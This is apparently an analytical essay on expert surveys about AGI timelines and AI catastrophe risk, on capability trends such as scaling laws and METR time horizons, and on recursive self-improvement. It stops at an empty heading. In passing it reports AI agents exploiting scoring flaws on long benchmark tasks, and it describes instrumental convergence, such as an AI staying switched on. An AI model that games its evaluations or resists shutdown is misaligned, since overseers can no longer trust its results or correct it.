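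In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050.

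The panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chances are lower. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 40% overall chance by 2050. The same expert gives a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 on the same condition, which is 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, and quoting 2050 as the panel's even-odds date makes AGI sound nearer than the experts think.

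People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2033. Those roles include physical work, and several attendees said they would have given an earlier year for computer jobs alone. The institute's definition doesn't require robots, but it is stricter about office work, because a system must beat most professionals in *every* office occupation. The different definitions probably explain some of the gap of 17 years or more, and the choice of respondents probably explains the rest.

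The panel has so far tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress in the short term. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one the following September. The median expert also predicted that the best AI score in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems would be 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that this looked like a substantial underestimate soon after the survey closed.

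In spring 2026 the experts predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

These misses are a reason to suspect that 2050 is also too late, though a panel that misjudged benchmarks could still be right about jobs. The experts' views have changed only a little. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked them to rate how large an effect AI would have by 2040, using a ten-point scale of technologies on which credit cards score seven and electricity eight. Their average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

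### Who answers

The 59 people at the summit also gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median is five times that of the 2023 survey of authors. The two figures are not quite comparable because the summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war, but this group considers AI the main one.

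The organisers warned readers that people who have made a career of preventing catastrophes are unlikely to think catastrophes improbable. Some commenters complained more narrowly that the invitations favoured one school of thought within AI safety and that attendees had been reading memos with a particular agenda. The organisers replied that many had probably filled in the survey before reading them. In any case, the 25% describes one community, whose members disagree a great deal.

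Field asked different kinds of expert to rate their agreement with the same statements, so differences in wording can't explain why their answers differed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.6 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics gave it 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

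Field's explanation is that many experts have never learned the arguments for worrying. The survey tested this with "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts surveyed, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

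Experts with this kind of knowledge tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, and the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

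Field also tried to change participants' minds by having each read one of four short texts, chosen at random. The texts ranged from a vivid account of near-future superintelligence to an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, and by about the same amount whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the texts about risk should have changed opinions more. But reading for under five minutes is a poor substitute for knowing a subject, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

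The survey's best-known result is that 78% of experts (77% in the paper's own table) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements, so the 78% figure doesn't measure how many experts are alarmed. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can think that bridge builders should worry about collapses and that newspapers exaggerate them.

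### Which disaster

Risk figures also differ because they refer to different events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That definition leaves out a future in which everyone survives but machines are permanently in charge, which the questions in the 2023 survey and at the summit included. It also covers disasters that fall far short of extinction.

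The institute asked for separate estimates for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe caused by AI:

| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
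| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the difference arises mainly because faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into taking precautions. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, so AI would account for most of the danger this century.

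The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but the median member of the public only 35%. Yet the public was more pessimistic about AI in general. Only 42% expected it to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. As with the UCL results, people's overall feelings about AI are a poor guide to how likely they think a particular disaster is.

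### How wording changes the numbers

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute also gave panelists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow one assumes a lot of progress. In that description, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make songs that listeners judge as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher, but slowly. There is no option for someone who expects AI to stall, and the word "slow" may encourage people to treat this much progress as the minimum.

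Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that panelists only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists had even thought that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, added that he saw no sign in the answers that people found that scenario too ambitious. Bouchard answered that the only way to find a framing effect is to compare answers to different versions of a question. That seems right, and it leaves the size of the effect unknown. The framing also matters for the risk study, where the 2% applies to a world in which AI is already a capable assistant. The study has no figure for a world in which progress stops.

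A second fault, easier to establish, was that the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, treated a predicted share of votes as a probability. The institute had asked panelists to predict *what percentage of the panel* would choose each scenario in 2030, but the announcement reported the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Likewise, two panelists may both answer 30% for "slow" when one is nearly certain of that share and the other is only guessing.

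The institute corrected the report in December 2025, and the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake doesn't affect the later question about AGI, because there the institute asked for the probability that a majority would agree.

The format of an answer can affect the result even more than the description of the event. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the same institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

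Murphy sees this as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, not as a framing effect in the usual sense. Either way, it is a reason for caution about the 5% in the surveys of AI researchers, who also answered in percentages. People may choose 5% because it feels like a small number. Nobody knows whether AI researchers would lower their answers as much if they saw the lightning example first. They have thought about AI more than most people, but not necessarily about the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million.

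### Slowing down

The surveys also differ on how fast AI should advance. In the 2024 UCL survey, four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour, Tech Brew reported. In the newer survey, reported in November 2026, a majority supported slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle sees this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

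Wanting to slow down is a stronger position than opposing the fastest possible pace, since someone happy with the present speed could oppose going faster without wanting to slow down. If the two samples were alike, opinion would have shifted by more than the difference between 40% and "more than half". But the results from the summit attendees and the UCL respondents show how much the choice of researchers can affect the answers, and we can't separate a change of opinion from a change of sample using the headline result alone.

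The table sets the main results beside the populations and questions that produced them.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from leading AI venues | October 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar; year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median 5%; 2047 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | Greatest worry about AI; whether AGI is inevitable | 3% named existential risk; 51% agreed |
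| Field | 111 AI experts | Published 2025 | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77–78% agreed |
| Safety leaders' summit | 59 attendees | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause; year with a 50% chance of AGI | Median 25%; 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Experts on its panel | April–May 2026 | Chance of AGI before 2100; year, if it happens | Median 80%; 2050 |
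| Forecasting Research Institute, risks | Experts on its panel | May–June 2026 | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Survey covered by Sandle | AI researchers | Reported November 2026 | Pace of frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping |

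## The capability evidence behind the expectation, and the doubts

Researchers who expect AGI within years mostly cite three trends. Models improve predictably as companies give them more computing power and better algorithms. AI agents, meaning models that work through a task step by step with tools such as a code editor, finish longer and longer tasks. And AI has passed tests and solved problems that looked out of reach two years ago. The trends are real, but most of the measured progress is on work that a computer can grade, and much of what people do for a living can't be graded that way.

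### Predictable returns from computing power

A language model first learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word) in a huge quantity of text. Researchers call this stage pretraining and measure the model's predictions by the "loss", the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. A model that gives the right word a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39 on that word, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69.

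In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the amount of computation in training, C, goes up:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant that they fitted to their results. Take a model with a loss of 3.00. Ten times the computation divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which brings it down to 2.67. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.38. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation, so the returns are poor, but they are dependable. A company can train some small models, extend the curve, and know roughly how a much larger model will score before paying for it. (Later versions of the formula add a constant that no amount of computation removes, because text is never completely predictable.)

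Better algorithms can have the same effect as more computation. A method that gets the same result with a sixth of the computation is equivalent to having six times as many chips. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms improved by about that much in a single year. Three years at that rate would be equivalent to having 216 times as much hardware.

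Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that perhaps 60% or 80% of progress comes from algorithms.

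If that is right, anyone who tracks AI by counting chips is missing most of the progress, and that progress is less predictable than the scaling law suggests. The law describes what more computation does with a given method, and nobody has a similar law for when someone will invent a better one.

### Loss and ability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

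The second line covers less than a year, so it is weaker evidence than the first. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the bend is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Mowshowitz also points out how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that time, so the improvement must have come from somewhere else. Most of it came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets out figures from Kaplan's post that show the effect:

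| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the gain largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but comes third. Loss, the quantity researchers can predict best, is therefore only loosely tied to ability, the one they care about. Even where the two move together, the formula does not predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

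### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made the best-known attempt to measure ability more directly. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon". METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and the time horizon is the length at which AI starts to fail.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes an average of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, which can be written as:

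p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a 10-hour task and a 20% chance on a 160-hour task.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the AI usually spends much less time on them. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

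METR's original tasks became too easy during 2026, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

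A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach ten working weeks in late 2027 and about two working years in late 2028. This projection explains much of the excitement about AGI, but it assumes that the trend continues.

The trend has sped up so far. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since the older set gave 165 days for models since 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

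Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was more than double the previous record, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

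### What the chart can bear

The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

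For forecasting AGI, the doubling time matters far more than the horizon lengths themselves. If every horizon were 2.3 times too long, AI would be only about four months behind where the chart puts it, at 3.6 months per doubling. But the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Most of the human times on the newest and longest tasks are also estimates.

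Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the historical rise look more impressive than it was. Recent results are less affected, because the leading models are well past 30 minutes, where equal multiples of length are close to equal steps in difficulty.

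Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. Without such units, exponential growth in a measure may not mean exponential growth in the underlying ability. This seems correct, but it doesn't refute the simpler claim that AI now does week-long tasks that it could not do a year ago.

Agents achieved some of those successes by exploiting flaws in the scoring. On tasks of over eight hours in METR's earlier set, reviewers rejected at least 16% of runs that had passed automatic scoring because of such exploits, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR checks for them and corrects the scores, but checking gets harder as tasks get longer.

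People also read more into the chart than METR does. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers and businesspeople share it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. METR's tasks come mainly from programming and related fields, have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and require no knowledge of a particular workplace. METR compares the horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, rather than someone who already knows the project.

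### Exams and open problems

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions across many academic subjects, intended to be about as hard as an exam could get. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best AI system scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model had tools, which slightly inflates the gain, but tools alone don't explain a rise of 66 points in under two years.

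When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, they warned that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI or an ability to do research, because every question has a known answer that a computer can check.

Open problems in mathematics avoid that limit, because nobody knows their answers. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier.

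These proofs show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already written. It is less clear how much they show about AI working alone, because Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. A batch of papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 is better evidence of that. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that an unreleased model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That would be an extraordinary output for a mathematics department, but a 91% failure rate would be unacceptable in most other kinds of work.

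### What the heads of DeepMind conclude

Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI, which he defthe system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer." In November, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that Minimal AGI, which only has to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, would arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The two forecasts are consistent because Legg's target is easier. *From AGI to ASI*, by their colleagues at Google DeepMind, was less specific in June 2026, allowing for AGI within a decade or less.

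Hassabis and Legg can see systems that outsiders can't. They also run a company that exists to build AGI, so their optimism isn't disinterested.

Legg's forecast depends little on AI's most spectacular results. Minimal AGI requires that AI stop failing at things ordinary people find easy, and the evidence for that is a good deal weaker. It doesn't require a high score on Humanity's Last Exam or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a typical person would fail nearly every question on the exam and could not begin the proof.

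### Whether current methods are enough

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people, mostly researchers. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

Whether the majority is right depends heavily on what counts as a current approach. If it means scaling up pretraining, OpenAI's loss figures support the majority, because the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning was applied to the same kind of model, and it arrived quickly. A researcher could have been right that gains from pretraining would run out and still have been badly wrong about how soon AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. The survey also predates the results of 2026,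 so the 76% reflects earlier opinion. Those results don't refute it, since a system that proves theorems may still fall short of AGI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the problem lies in the design of language models. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance *e* of taking the answer off course. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of being right. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and almost zero for one of 10,000.

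On this account, a proof with 17 million lines should be impossible. It was possible because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can then try again. Reasoning models also detect some of their own mistakes without an outside checker. So the formula fails where errors are caught, but it still partly applies to tasks like a long business plan, when an early mistake only comes to light a year later.

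LeCun also argues that text alone teaches a system too little about the world. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because they already understand how objects move and what happens when they collide. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a different architecture, which learns from video and other sensory data. It predicts a compressed description of what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel, and ignores unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. The system can then plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the best one.

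The 2026 achievements in mathematics and code barely affect this argument, because neither subject involves the physical world. They show, however, that AI can do a great deal without such an architecture. Whether that matters for AGI depends on the definition, since HLMI includes physical work such as plumbing and Minimal AGI doesn't. LeCun has held to the argument, giving up his job at Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company based on the alternative.

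### Learning on the job

Today's models don't improve with experience on the job, as a new employee often does over the first year. Training sets what a model knows, and the model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends unless the software around it saves notes. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test because it lacks it.

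Saved notes help models more than many people expected. Astra scored almost perfectly on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 once the set-up preserved its reasoning between requests, so a model can learn something new within a task if it can reread its earlier reasoning. However, a few hours in a simple environment is very different from a year in a job, and mastering one environment does not make a model better at the next.

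This doubt also limits what we can infer about employment from METR's chart. An AI with a 40-hour horizon matches a newcomer who has a week to do a task, but people who have been in an office for years do most of its work.

### Reliability and judgement

A 50% success rate is good enough for a mathematician, who can throw away the failed proofs, but not for an airline. METR also reports horizons at 80% reliability, which are several times shorter than the 50% horizons but grow at about the same rate. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take far more tasks. On the simplified curve above, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of 24 minutes.

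Figures from inside the AI companies suggest shorter time horizons than METR's chart does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff had given to AI. At 80% reliability, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

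A constant 33-fold gap would weaken the forecasts less than it might seem, because at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the chart by only about 18 months. But Naam, an investor, finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. If so, the delay keeps getting longer. The comparison covers only four months, though, and its METR side is an estimate based on a different index. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff gave the models may have been impossible. OpenAI agrees with the main point, that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on the tidier ones in METR's original set.

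In a similar check, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI actually do. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Which model is best also depends on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematical part of that index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

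The most likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. A computer can check a proof or run a program thousands of times a day, but it can't check whether a research project was worth starting, which even people may not know for years. METR's update therefore included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's research, and the staff found none of them good enough. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

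Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic, told MIT Technology Review that these failures were no surprise, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). He welcomed the move to more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. But the models are improving at tasks that call for judgement. A year ago, METR's staff rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and they now rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure how fast the models are improving, so there is not yet a doubling time for judgement like the one behind the confident forecasts for coding.

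## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Forecasts of AGI mostly extend past trends, and people did nearly all the research behind those trends. If AI systems take over a large share of AI research, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress could be much faster than the trends suggest. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, he wrote, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

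The loop begins with AI systems doing some of the tasks of AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments and analysing results. That research produces a better model, which then does more of the tasks, or does them better, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose an AI agent finds a way to train models with 10% less computation. Its company uses the saved computation to train a better model, which searches for the next 10%. If the better model finds it sooner, progress accelerates. If the easy savings have already been found and the search takes longer despite the better model, AI still helps improve AI, but progress slows.

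Good imagined a machine that needs no help, but people can do some of the steps. At an October 2026 event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer's working group asked whether that still counts as recursive self-improvement. Conitzer thinks that if it does, recursive self-improvement is already happening, and the open question is whether it accelerates.

### Better researchers and harder ideas

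A simple growth model shows what the answer depends on. Let A stand for the capability of AI. Its growth rate, in percent per year, is proportional to a power of A:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

The constant c sets today's pace, λ (lambda) measures the return to research effort, and β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If AI does the research, doubling A doubles the effort, which by itself would make progress 2^λ times as fast. But the remaining ideas are 2^β times as hard to find, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

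If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this many months:

| Doubling | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| Sixth | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Eleventh | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| First ten together | 70 | 120 | 242 |

When λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take a finite total of 12 / (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. The formula therefore implies that A would become infinite within eight years. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, and 93 months is not a forecast. When λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and progress keeps slowing without ever stopping.

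In the early years, it is hard to tell which case applies. After two doublings, the accelerating case is only about three months ahead of the slowing one, and measures of AI capability are noisy enough to hide a gap of that size.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the parts of research other than thinking. A new training method has to be tested in an experiment, which takes time and computing power, and someone has to judge whether to trust the result. A cleverer researcher may need fewer experiments but can't make a training run finish sooner.

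Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, if AI does half the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.98 times faster. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses this law to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of some tasks may do little for overall progress if many stubborn bottlenecks remain. But the result depends heavily on how much of the work AI speeds up. At the same hundredfold speed-up, research goes about 9 times faster if AI does 90% of the work, and about 50 times faster if it does 99%.

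It is hard to tell from figures on code how tight the bottlenecks are. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as many lines of code because of its Mythos model. In a LessWrong post, Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck on code and had taken half of everyone's time, no coding tool could more than double the output. So either the other work got faster too, or researchers now write code they would not have bothered with before, and eight times the code brings much less than eight times the progress. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute his modelling.

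Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds some of these limits into a model that weighs the same two forces as λ and β:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability raises research productivity, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The new term, χ, is the share of the gain that remains after testing, human review and the other steps between a promising result and a finished model. Gains grow from one generation of models to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

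With invented values of 1.2 for *a* and 0.8 for σ, R is 1.5 if none of the gain is lost, and the loop accelerates. If slow human review halves the gain, R falls to 0.75 and the loop no longer accelerates, even though the AI is just as capable.

Burtsev also accounts for delay. An improvement speeds up research only once it is in a working successor, so a gain can grow at most R-fold in each development cycle, however much research a company does. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, which is fast but not an overnight explosion. An accelerating loop can also stop accelerating as ideas get harder to find. But companies that learn from each other's advances can form an accelerating loop together even if none of them would on its own.

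### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most saw it more as something that would speed up all the other risks than as a separate danger. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

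Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. Those who saw little risk were largely academics, but at least four of the nine academics must have been among the 20 who named the risk.

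Both groups had explanations for the divide. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched years of objections to AI progress turn out to be false. Researchers at the companies also acknowledged that believers are more likely to join them, and more sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. In universities, peer review rewards criticism, and an academic who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This doesn't settle who is right, but it suggests that neither group's opinion comes from the evidence alone.

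Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, and at least 11 of those interviewees must also have named automated AI research as a risk. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

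The 25 participants are not a representative sample, so the 20 who agreed don't show that 80% of AI researchers do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found seven of the participants through papers on automated research, and recruited ten through personal networks and recommendations.

One company researcher suggested watching for when AI could do 40-hour tasks, which might take "another five doublings". By METR's measure, the best models could do such tasks by November 2026, about fifteen months after the suggestion.

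### What OpenAI's agents do

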